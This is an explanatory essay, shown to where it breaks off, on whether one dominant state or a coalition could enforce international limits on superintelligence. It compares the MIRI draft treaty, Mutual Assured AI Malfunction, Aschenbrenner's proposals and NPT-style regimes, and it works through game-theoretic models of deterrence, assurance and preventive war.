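# Can one dominant power enforce cooperation on AI, or does enforcement create hegemony?

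## What would it mean for one power to enforce limits on AI?

Several writers on AI policy want states to agree on a limit to AI development, and want a state or group of states strong enough to punish anyone who exceeds it. Most of them give the United States a leading role. They take much of the idea from the control of nuclear weapons, where a treaty, inspections and pressure from powerful governments have together worked against the spread of the bomb. Critics reply that a state able to restrain all others could exempt itself, and that the result would be domination rather than cooperation.

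The limit usually concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People want such a limit for different reasons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) mainly fear that developers would lose control of a superintelligence and that humanity would die out as a result. They set out their proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also worry about what happens if the builder keeps control, because a state with sole command of superintelligence could override all its rivals, possibly for good. A lead that large is usually called a decisive strategic advantage.

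### Why states race when they would rather not

Suppose two states can both build more capable AI, and both know that it may go badly wrong. Each would rather both stop than both race, but each controls only its own choice. A state that continues takes the lead if its rival stops, and avoids being at its rival's mercy if the rival continues. Continuing looks better in either case, so both continue and end up in a race that neither wanted. Restraint here means staying within an agreed limit on AI development, and defection means going past it.

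States can end up competing over AI even if none of them is aggressive. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that, with no authority above states, governments focus on their own relative strength because threats can appear without warning and help may not come. They also expect this pressure to distort judgments of risk. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI system if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the tolerable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

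Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would likely take a couple of years to reach the same point. These rough estimates from 2025 measure the time to reach that year's frontier. Scher and colleagues leave open how far superintelligence lies beyond it.

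An outside penalty reduces the incentive to defect in two ways. A lead in AI is less attractive if it brings sanctions, a cut-off from chip supplies or a wrecked data centre. The penalty also eases the fear that drives the race, because a government that expects someone to punish its rival for cheating has less need to cheat first. The enforcer, the state that detects and punishes defection, can do this without changing what other governments want, but it must make the penalty likely and heavy enough to outweigh the gain. It must also give its targets assurance, meaning grounds for believing that it will leave them alone if they comply.

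All this assumes that governments prefer a joint halt to a race. Scher and colleagues grant that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues add that armed forces want some of the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger one. If a government would rather race than stop, even if everyone else stopped too, a penalty coerces it rather than helping it reach an outcome it already wanted.

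### Dominant powers, hegemony and the nuclear model

A dominant power is a state that can harm any other state in ways the other cannot easily return or escape. It can deter or hinder a forbidden action by withholding supplies or by using sanctions, sabotage or force. Any state could fill this role, but writers on AI mostly have the United States in mind, partly because American companies design most of the chips that supply compute, the processing power developers use to train and run AI models.

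Hegemony is a lasting position in which one state sets rules for others that it need not follow itself. Dominance makes hegemony possible, but a dominant power that followed the AI limits it enforced on others would not be a hegemon by this definition. Critics doubt that any state would keep doing so.

A non-proliferation regime is a set of treaties, inspections, supply controls and penalties that keeps a technology from spreading to more holders. States that already have the technology may be allowed to keep it. The best-known example is based on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others get them, and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other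 members give up nuclear weapons and in return may share in the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert material from civilian work to bombs. Its inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities under agreements that each country makes with the agency. The IAEA can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but only states can impose sanctions or use force. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, withdrew and built them too.

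President Eisenhower announced the Atoms for Peace policy in 1953, before the NPT, and under it the United States offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. Some AI proposals explicitly draw on it, as *Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace* points out, because it shows a leading power sharing a technology's benefits while trying to contain its dangers.

One state, a coalition, or two rivals acting together could enforce a limit on AI. If one state enforces it, that state decides what counts as a violation and carries out the punishment, and no one can punish it. If a coalition does, several governments have to agree or at least go along, though one member may supply most of the force. If two rivals do, each can also hold the other to the limit. The main proposals mix these forms, and none has one state acting entirely alone, though the oldest comes closest.

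### Win first, then offer terms

In *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would draw the leading AI companies into a national project like the one that built the atomic bomb. He argued that the United States and its allies had to reach superintelligence before China did, with limits on everyone else to follow.

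He put the steps in this order because he did not trust a treaty signed during a close race. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that "breakout", a rush past the agreed limit, would be too easy and too rewarding. He drew a comparison with Cold War arms control, which in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a cheat who built some more gained little. A world with no warheads would be far less stable, he argued, because anyone who started a crash programme could outgun all the others. He thought an AI treaty would be unstable in the same way if a few months' lead in superintelligence is enough to win a conflict.

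In his view, a lead of about two years would achieve what a treaty could not. The leader could slow down for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment, and still stay ahead. Its rivals would see that they could not win and would negotiate.

The enforcer in this plan is an American-led alliance of democracies. *IV. The Project* names Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries as candidates. Aschenbrenner modeled the alliance on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. He hoped the allies would contribute talent and factories and also check one another's use of superintelligence.

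The alliance would offer other states, including non-democracies, a deal similar to Atoms for Peace and the NPT. They would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI systems they deploy, and accept restrictions on applications with military potential. In return, they would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the alliance would not use it offensively against them. China would get the same kind of deal, with a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs, once it was clear that the United States would win.

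Aschenbrenner wrote more about the bargain than the penalty. American leadership would develop the regime and "if necessary, enforce" it, and he held that American military power had ultimately backed the nuclear regime too. The power to enforce the regime would come from superintelligence itself. By his account, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in the 1991 Gulf War while losing 31, and he thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. The ban on building superintelligence would bind every state outside the alliance and none inside it, which is the basis of the hegemony objection.

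*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that compared his forecasts with the record up to May 2026, rated most of the technical predictions it examined as correct, supported or on track. But his political programme had mostly not come about. The AI companies had not merged, democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and Washington had loosened its export controls, the rules that require government permission before chips and similar goods go to foreigners. Some of the dates he predicted had not yet arrived.

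### Rivals who threaten each other's projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect China to act well before it would negotiate in Aschenbrenner's scenario. Satellites would spot a national superintelligence project, and missiles could reach it. They argue that Beijing would not wait for a rival to win and dictate terms, or stand by while that rival risked losing control of its own AI. From this they derive a kind of enforcement that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any attack would bring ruinous retaliation.

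Under MAIM, each major power watches the others' AI projects and disables any that looks like a bid for complete dominance or risks a loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues regard "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research and each generation designs the next, as the most dangerous activity. They think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, and they also propose it as a policy for keeping that situation stable.

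The penalties escalate. First, spies learn what a project is doing. Insiders or hackers may then tamper with its training data or make its chips fail more often, in ways the owner could mistake for ordinary faults. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary and want states to improve their cyberattacks to avoid them. They doubt that a developer could escape by building underground. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build, would push the total cost into the several hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

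A state that makes no bid for dominance gets to keep its data centres running, but this works only if its rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, so that no inspector learns its secrets. They also want each side to know in advance which actions belong to which rung of the escalation ladder, and they would place large data centres far from cities. They do not intend the stand-off to last for decades. In their view, the threat of sabotage should push states towards openness and verification, since a state that can show what it is doing is less likely to be attacked.

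Non-proliferation has a narrower target in this scheme than in Aschenbrenner's. Great powers can deter one another, but terrorists and small pariah states may not respond to threats, so the powers deny them advanced AI instead. Governments would license sales of high-end AI chips, track each resale or relocation, and send officers to confirm that the chips are where their owners declared them. Offenders would face fines, criminal charges or an end to future shipments. Software on the chips could also estimate their location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut them down in the wrong country. Developers would have to protect the weights of their most advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft. All the major powers have an interest in these measures despite their other disagreements, and none requires a major power to stop building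 AI.

### Non-proliferation with norms of use

Oxford's AI Governance Initiative makes a more tentative case. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare forms of control over a dangerous technology. For powerful technologies with military uses, they find only one multilateral form with a strong historical precedent. They call it NPT+, which combines non-proliferation rules on who may hold the technology with norms of use for those who do. In the nuclear regime it is modelled on, the states that hold weapons or supply nuclear materials do much of the enforcing. Members without weapons may not acquire them. Violators risk sanctions and the loss of supplies, and members in good standing have access to civilian technology.

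*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines what the non-proliferation half might look like for AI. An International AI Agency would monitor and certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states with certified regulation could import advanced chips. The countries that sell chips would enforce this, building on existing export controls. A joint public-private project of the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs, so this scheme, like Aschenbrenner's, would leave the most capable models under allied control.

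Emery-Xu and colleagues compare NPT+ with two alternatives. In the first, states would restrict the development and use of AI and verify that everyone complies. This would address more of the risks, but some verification problems may have no technical solution. They also find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. In the second, states would entrust advanced AI to an "International Monopoly", an arrangement that many scholars and policymakers preferred for atomic energy in the early nuclear era. Monitoring could then be less invasive, but states might have to give up some sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation may be the necessary foundation for governing AI, but that AI may have characteristics that make non-proliferation work less well than it has for nuclear weapons. They conclude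 that it is too soon to tell which of the three is most feasible.

### Two rivals at the head of a coalition

Scher and colleagues choose restriction with verification, and they would apply it to the great powers too. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains that the MIRI agreement would stop anyone, including superpowers and corporations, from creating dangerous AI, whereas the non-proliferation measures of Hendrycks and colleagues keep it out of the hands of terrorists and rogue actors. Its preferred comparison is a wartime alliance between enemies, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also discusses how Washington and Beijing could agree to slow AI development.

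In the MIRI draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council and are at first its only members. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto decisions by the technical body that handles inspections and thresholds from day to day. Each country also runs its own intelligence effort to check on the other, and the technical body must share whatever it learns with both. Challenge inspections, which give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, also require consensus, so either power could refuse one on its own soil, though refusing would do little to reassure the other.

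The central prohibition limits the size of training runs, which Scher and colleagues measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Computation in a new training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; only listed techniques |
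| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ceiling is below what developers had already used. Further training of older models would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. Within 120 days, members would move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. They would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues regret this ban but consider it unavoidable, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year, and a limit on computation alone would soon become ineffective.

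A violation would first bring diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. In a post about countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI's governance team lists the later steps as cyber interference, then seizing or disabling hardware, and in extreme cases destroying models and programmes. Both members and non-members would face these measures if they moved towards superintelligence.

The post discusses countries outside the agreement at length because a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would defeat the agreement's purpose. The NPT has survived four additional nuclear-armed states, but Scher and colleagues do not believe that an AI agreement could survive one comparable failure. Countries outside the agreement also pose lesser dangers. A member might hide forbidden research in one, scarce researchers might emigrate there, and companies there could undercut competitors that pay to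 comply.

MIRI's remedy is to reward countries for joining and penalise them for staying out. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical assistance and help with costs. Non-members would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members would bar imports of non-members' AI services and could add trade sanctions and visa bans. Nobody under a member's jurisdiction could fund, host, equip or provide training for forbidden research in any country. The post cites the sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of such pressure.

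Leaving the agreement would be harder than joining it. A member that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. States that never signed would face the same threat without having agreed to the limit. They would be subject to a rule made by two dominant powers, although those powers, unlike a hegemon, would also be bound by it.

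## When does the threat of punishment sustain cooperation?

The size of the penalty needed to keep a state within an AI limit depends on how often the enforcer punishes violators, whether it leaves compliant states alone, and what it does with its own AI projects. The example below illustrates these relationships with invented payoffs that keep the arithmetic easy.

### How heavy a penalty?

Two states each choose between restraint and racing. In each cell, the first number is what State A gets and the second is what State B gets.

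| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does better by racing, whether the other holds back (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). So both race and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced such failures to the lack of an international sovereign.

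Suppose an outside enforcer imposes a penalty F on any racing state with probability p, which reduces the average payoff from racing by pF. A's payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 5 − pF, so restraint becomes a best reply to restraint once pF is at least 2. An enforcer that punishes 40 percent of violations needs a penalty of at least 5, while one that punishes 10 percent needs at least 20. This assumes that governments care only about average payoffs, but a government willing to gamble might ignore a small chance of a huge loss.

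An enforcer that is slightly too weak to stop both states from racing might still stop one, leaving the other to take the lead alone. If pF lies between 1 and 2, a state does better by racing when its rival holds back, but better by holding back when its rival races. In the stable outcomes, one state therefore races while the other holds back, and each has a reason to move first.

### Who would supply the punishment?

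In reality, some state has to pay for the spying and sanctions that enforcement requires, and accept the lost trade. In the 1970s and 1980s, scholars debated hegemonic stability theory, the claim that open or cooperative orders need one leading state to supply and enforce them. In this literature, a "hegemon" is a dominant power, whether or not it follows its own rules.

Most of these scholars were writing about trade and money. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the depression of the 1930s was so long and deep partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. The political scientist Robert Gilpin put more weight on the dominant state's own interests, arguing that it builds an order that suits it and that this order weakens as the state's lead shrinks. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane 1982) summarised the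 theory as the view that strong international regimes develop more easily when power is concentrated in one state. By the end of the decade, *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner 1989) described it as the most prominent approach among American political scientists to postwar economic relations between the advanced capitalist countries.

The theory relies on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped provide them. A limit that prevents a runaway superintelligence would be a public good, and every state would prefer that another state enforce it. Suppose a state loses 4 by punishing a violator, and an ordinary state gains 3 when the limit is restored. No ordinary state would act alone, but a dominant state that gained 5 would, and the others would benefit without contributing.

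Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated a benevolent version of the theory, in which the leader provides the benefit, from a coercive one, in which it makes others contribute. Both versions assume that the benefit is a public good and that states cannot act collectively, but Snidal doubted the second assumption. In the numbers above, two ordinary states could split the cost of 4, contributing 2 each and gaining 3 each. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought Snidal's argument was faulty but used a different model to reach much the same conclusion, that cooperation does not have to vanish when a hegemon declines.

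Restraint on AI is only partly a public good. Everyone benefits from being safe from a runaway system, but being the only state with advanced AI benefits that state alone. A dominant power that enforces restraint is well placed to become that state.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane gave further reasons why cooperation might outlast a dominant power. States deal with each other repeatedly, and institutions help them by supplying information and making new agreements easier to reach. Repetition can replace the enforcer in the example. If the two states face the same choice every year, and each races permanently once the other has raced, a state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. Neither state gains by cheating if both value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

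The threat of punishment works only if the victim can still retaliate next year. If one round of racing gives the cheat a decisive strategic advantage, the cheat may keep getting a payoff of 5 while the victim gets 0, and restraint is then the worse choice however patient the players are. Aschenbrenner feared something like this when he dismissed an AI treaty. If he was right about how much a short lead is worth, punishment can deter cheating only if it comes before the race is over.

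### Would the enforcer carry out its threat?

The probability p is the chance that the enforcer detects racing multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If the enforcer detects 80 percent of violations and the target thinks there is a 50 percent chance it will act, p is 0.4. If the target comes to think that chance is only 25 percent, p halves and the necessary penalty doubles to 10. The target's beliefs matter most because the threat is meant to deter it from racing in the first place.

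Targets have reason to doubt a threat of punishment, since carrying it out usually harms the enforcer too. Sanctions hurt its own exporters, and an attack may bring retaliation. Once the target has raced, a penalty that only hurts the target gains the enforcer little beyond a reputation for keeping its word. If the penalty also stops the forbidden project, the enforcer has a reason to impose it even when nobody else is watching. Withholding chips and sabotaging data centres are both penalties of this kind, if they work.

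Threats in general have a poor record. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. Stronger states of all nationalities succeeded in 36 percent of their attempts at compellence, which means making a state change what it is already doing. These rates probably understate what threats achieve, because when deterrence works, fear of punishment keeps a government from ever starting a forbidden project, and there is no ultimatum to count.

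Enforcing an AI limit would involve both deterrence and compellence. Most countries have no frontier AI project, so an enforcer would only need to deter them from starting one. But the MIRI draft sets its ceiling below the scale that leading developers have already reached, so an enforcer would have to compel them to stop.

Governments try to make their threats more believable by issuing them in public, moving military forces, or making commitments that are hard to undo. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Miles Brundage suggests a range of responses, each with a clear trigger, from limits on access to computing power, through tariffs and embargoes, to the threat of military action in extreme cases. This makes sense because a mild penalty can deter more than a severe one if the target thinks it is much more likely.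 A penalty of 5 that the target thinks 40 percent likely reduces the expected value of racing by 2, whereas a penalty of 100 that it thinks 1 percent likely reduces it by only 1.

Severe threats are hardest to make against a state with nuclear weapons. In another chapter of the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, would probably not change this. To escape retaliation, an attacker would need either to destroy the target's nuclear forces in one strike or to build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The target could also deploy decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or smuggle small warheads into the attacker's territory.

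Fearon compares a conventional conflict between major powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such an auction if it cares more about the issue.

If Fearon is right, no state can be a dominant power over China or Russia in the full sense, even after winning an AI race. Aschenbrenner's coalition might easily defeat a conventional army and still not dare to invade a nuclear-armed rival. It could still impose milder penalties, because a government is unlikely to risk nuclear war over a shipment of chips. The argument is weaker if AI advances so fast that the target has no time for countermeasures. Fearon admits that a delay in countermeasures could matter in conventional warfare, but he thinks a nuclear-armed state has too many options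 for an attacker to block them all.

### What if complying does not help?

Pauly thinks that scholars and officials have neglected assurance, the target's confidence that it won't be punished if it complies. By his count, American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain an average of thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

Let q be the probability that the enforcer punishes a state that has complied. Restraint now yields 3 − qF and racing yields 5 − pF, so restraint is the best reply to restraint when (p − q)F is at least 2. With p = 0.4, raising q from 0 to 0.2 doubles the minimum penalty from 5 to 10. If the enforcer punishes compliant states as often as racing ones, no penalty is large enough to deter racing.

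The heavier penalty restores deterrence, but it also means the compliant state expects to lose 2 to undeserved punishment. That leaves it with 1, the same as it would get in an unrestrained race. If q were any higher, the compliant state would prefer the race to enforced cooperation.

F therefore has an upper limit if states are free to stay out of the arrangement. With p still at 0.4, F can be anywhere between about 5.7 and 40 if q is 0.05, but must be exactly 10 if q is 0.2. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an informal draft from 2026, applies similar algebra to AI developers. Heavier fines and better detection both discourage cheating, but only heavier fines also discourage joining.

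Some undeserved punishment would come from honest mistakes. Brundage doubts that outside signals alone can show whether computing power is being used for civilian or military purposes, or whether that use is authorised. An enforcer that relies on satellite images and power consumption could easily mistake a permitted data centre for a forbidden project.

Pauly worries more about punishment that the enforcer, or someone on its side, intends. An enforcer may want to attack anyway and issue demands only as cover. It may want to weaken a rival further or make an example of it. In 1975, after Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger urged air strikes even once the crew's release was secure.

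Sincere coercers can also end up punishing a state that has done what they asked. They often attach several demands to one penalty, so a country that halted its AI projects might still lose access to chips because of a territorial dispute or its human rights record. New quarrels can have the same effect. In August 2023, the United States agreed to release $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue in return for five detainees. Iran freed them, but Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel before Iran had received any of the money. Washington then pressed Qatar, which held the money, to freeze it again.

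Coalitions add to the danger because their members may want different things. In 1757, the British garrison of Fort William Henry surrendered to a French general on agreed terms. France's Native allies, who felt cheated of the plunder they had fought for, attacked the retreating column and killed or wounded dozens. The MIRI coalition would face a similar problem if one member accepted a target's compliance while another kept its sanctions in place.

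Compliance can also reveal information that leads to harsher demands. A country that opened its data centres to inspectors might expose past violations, or show that it was further ahead than others had thought.

Pauly's central claim is that coercers face an "assurance dilemma", in which making their threats more believable tends to make their assurances less so. Suppose an enforcer recruits allies and passes sanctions laws, which raises p from 0.4 to 0.6. If it also loses some control over when the punishment stops, q might rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The gap between p and q then shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, so the necessary penalty rises from about 6.7 to 10 even though the threat is more believable.

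To reduce q, Pauly recommends that coercers attach a separate penalty to each demand, stop allies with further demands from wrecking the deal, and tell the target what the coercers already know about its past violations. For AI, an enforcer might reserve one set of chip restrictions for enforcing the agreed limit and never use it in other disputes.

Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, doubts that weak assurances are enough to explain war. In his model, two states bargain over a prize in each of two periods, and the state making the offers cannot commit to keeping its terms. The other state foresees this and asks for more at the start. The first state must then offer more, but the two can still reach a deal.

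War does become more likely in his model when one side is much stronger, but for a different reason. The strong state hopes for a decisive victory that would free it from ever making concessions. Debs also questions Todd Sechser's earlier argument that weak states fight strong ones to build a reputation for toughness. Sechser's result requires the weak state to think another encounter is more likely than the strong state does, and Debs sees no clear reason why it would.

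His point about bargaining fits the example. With p = 0.4, q = 0.2 and F still at 5, restraint yields 2 and racing yields 3. Paying the state 1 for restraint would make the two equal, as would doubling the penalty, but the payment leaves a compliant state with 3 instead of 1. Pauly objects that rewards do not remove a target's suspicion, which is fair if the enforcer can later take back what it gave. Debs's objection is strongest where the enforcer can adjust the terms. A ban on superintelligence leaves little to bargain over, but an enforcer can still vary the compensation it offers.

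### What if the enforcer races too?

So far the enforcer has been outside the game. Now suppose State A is the enforcer and can race without punishment. State B gets 0 by holding back and 1 − pF by racing, so B complies once pF is at least 1. Any penalty heavy enough for mutual restraint is therefore more than enough to make B hold back while A races. With p = 0.4, a penalty of 5 supports both outcomes, and 2.5 is enough for one-sided restraint.

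The enforcer, A, can then choose between a payoff of 3 from mutual restraint and 5 from racing alone. It prefers to race unless racing reduces its payoff by more than 2, for example through the risk of losing control of its AI. B cannot deter A from racing because, by assumption, B cannot punish A.

The enforcer's position is less comfortable under a different set of payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, to show how advocates of racing see it. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

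| | Payoffs in the example above | Payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest pF for mutual restraint | 2 | 1 |
| Smallest pF for B to comply while A races | 1 | 2 |

With their payoffs and a pF between 1 and 2, B would respect the limit only as long as A did. The results differ because in the first set of payoffs a state gains most by pulling ahead of a restrained rival, while in the second it gains most by not falling behind a racing one. Both sets rank the outcomes in the same order, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading anything into their numbers beyond that ranking. The ranking alone therefore does not determine whether a target would respect a limit from which the enforcer is exempt. An enforcer that could raise pF above 2 would secure B's compliance under either set.

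pF might have to be much higher. If B's government believes that falling behind means permanent subjection, it might value one-sided restraint at −10 instead of 0. With the other payoffs from the first set, pF would then have to reach 11.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not accept that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing also harms the racer, by making it more likely that humans lose control of AI, that someone misuses it, or that a frightened rival starts a war. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. If they are right about the harms, an enforcer that understood them would restrain itself, but a target that understood them would hold back without being threatened. Enforcement therefore matters most when governments disagree about the danger, and an enforcer that underestimates the danger will race.

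An enforcer may also race when doing so leaves the two states worse off overall, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose that A's racing brings each state an expected loss of 1.5. A still gets 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, while B gets −1.5. Their combined payoff is 2, compared with 6 under mutual restraint.

B might even sign an agreement to this effect. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber described "go-it-alone power", the ability of some states to proceed without others and so remove the status quo as an option. The states left behind may then join an arrangement willingly, even though they preferred the status quo. If A is going to race anyway, B can no longer get the 3 that mutual restraint would have brought. An offer to share some of the benefits of AI, worth 1.5 to B, is better than the 1 it would get by racing without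 punishment, but only half of what it would have had under mutual restraint. Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and offer terms afterwards would put other states in this position, so their signing would not show that they had gained from the American lead.

### Why might a state strike first?

A target might also refuse both options and fight, or the enforcer might attack before the target becomes too strong. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that rational states almost always have a settlement that both would prefer to a costly war. The two main obstacles he identified are that states may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and that they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

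A separate example shows how a commitment problem can cause a war. Two rival states divide something worth 100 this year and again next year. If they fight now, each loses 10, and the winner takes the full 100 in both years. The stronger state would win 80 percent of the time today, so war now is worth 150 to it (80 percent of 200, minus 10).

Next year, after a breakthrough in AI, the stronger state's rival would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war. The rival could then expect 70 from fighting over that year's 100, and would accept nothing less. Even if the stronger state received everything this year, it could count on at most 130 over the two years. It expects more from attacking now, so it attacks. A deal that gave it 160 over the two years would leave both sides better off than war, but the rival cannot commit to giving up that much once it has the upper hand. If the shift were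 smaller, and the stronger state's chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, it could get up to 170 by waiting, and the two could settle.

Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks meant to exploit the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. A limit on AI could cause a dispute of the last kind, because a state that gives up advanced AI may be weaker in its next quarrel with the enforcer, especially if the enforcer has kept its own.

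*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. Rivals can therefore try to deter the investment. If they can see it perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If a state can hide it, that state is tempted to finish in secret, and its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence. Secrecy therefore lowers p and raises q. Inspections could raise p by catching more violators and lower q by clearing more innocent states.

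*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that builds on Fearon's work, argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state finishes building superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible if a developer cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. An enforcer could attack a target that seemed close to a breakthrough, and a target could attack an enforcer that kept racing while enforcing a ban.

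Such wars may be rarer than these arguments imply. Models of preventive war usually assume that states can foresee how power will shift. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states must estimate future power from past and present capabilities, and they fight less often than in the standard models, though commitment problems still cause some wars. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or how much military power it will bring, so a government may decide to wait. Fearon's later argument about nuclear weapons is another reason to expect fewer wars, because a rival's breakthrough is less alarming to a state that can still destroy the rival's cities.

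That reassurance works only if leaders believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. A government could attack out of a mistaken fear that its rival was about to escape nuclear retaliation.

### Beyond two states

The two-player game makes enforcement look easier than it would be with many players. In that game, a violation disrupts cooperation between only two players. But if Scher and colleagues are right that a single superintelligence anywhere would defeat the purpose of a limit, a violation by any one state would defeat it for all of them. If ten states were able to build a superintelligence, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all ten would comply is only about 60 percent.

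The game also treats each state as a single decision-maker. In practice, companies build most frontier AI and may want to race when their government does not. The enforcer has internal divisions too. Pauly points out that in 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia, so Moscow had less reason to rely on a president's promise of relief.

Both players in the example know all the payoffs. Debs shows that when states are unsure of each other's strength and resolve, a strong state may make a harsh demand because it hopes the weak one will collapse in the first battle. The weak state may refuse because it hopes to survive that battle and then outlast an opponent reluctant to fight a long war. Both states can be rational and expect to succeed. Debs interprets the Pacific War between Japan and the United States this way. A state might similarly defy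 an enforcer if it thought it could hide enough chips to survive the first round of sanctions.

Finally, real states can race in small steps. A government might train a model slightly above the permitted size, then a slightly larger one, and no single step would seem to justify a war or a full embargo. An enforcer whose only penalty is severe may let each step pass until the government is far over the limit, which is another argument for Brundage's graded responses.

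## How far did American pressure stop the spread of nuclear weapons?

According to *Durable institution under fire?*, more than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. Diplomats negotiating the NPT in the 1960s expected many more nuclear-armed states. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

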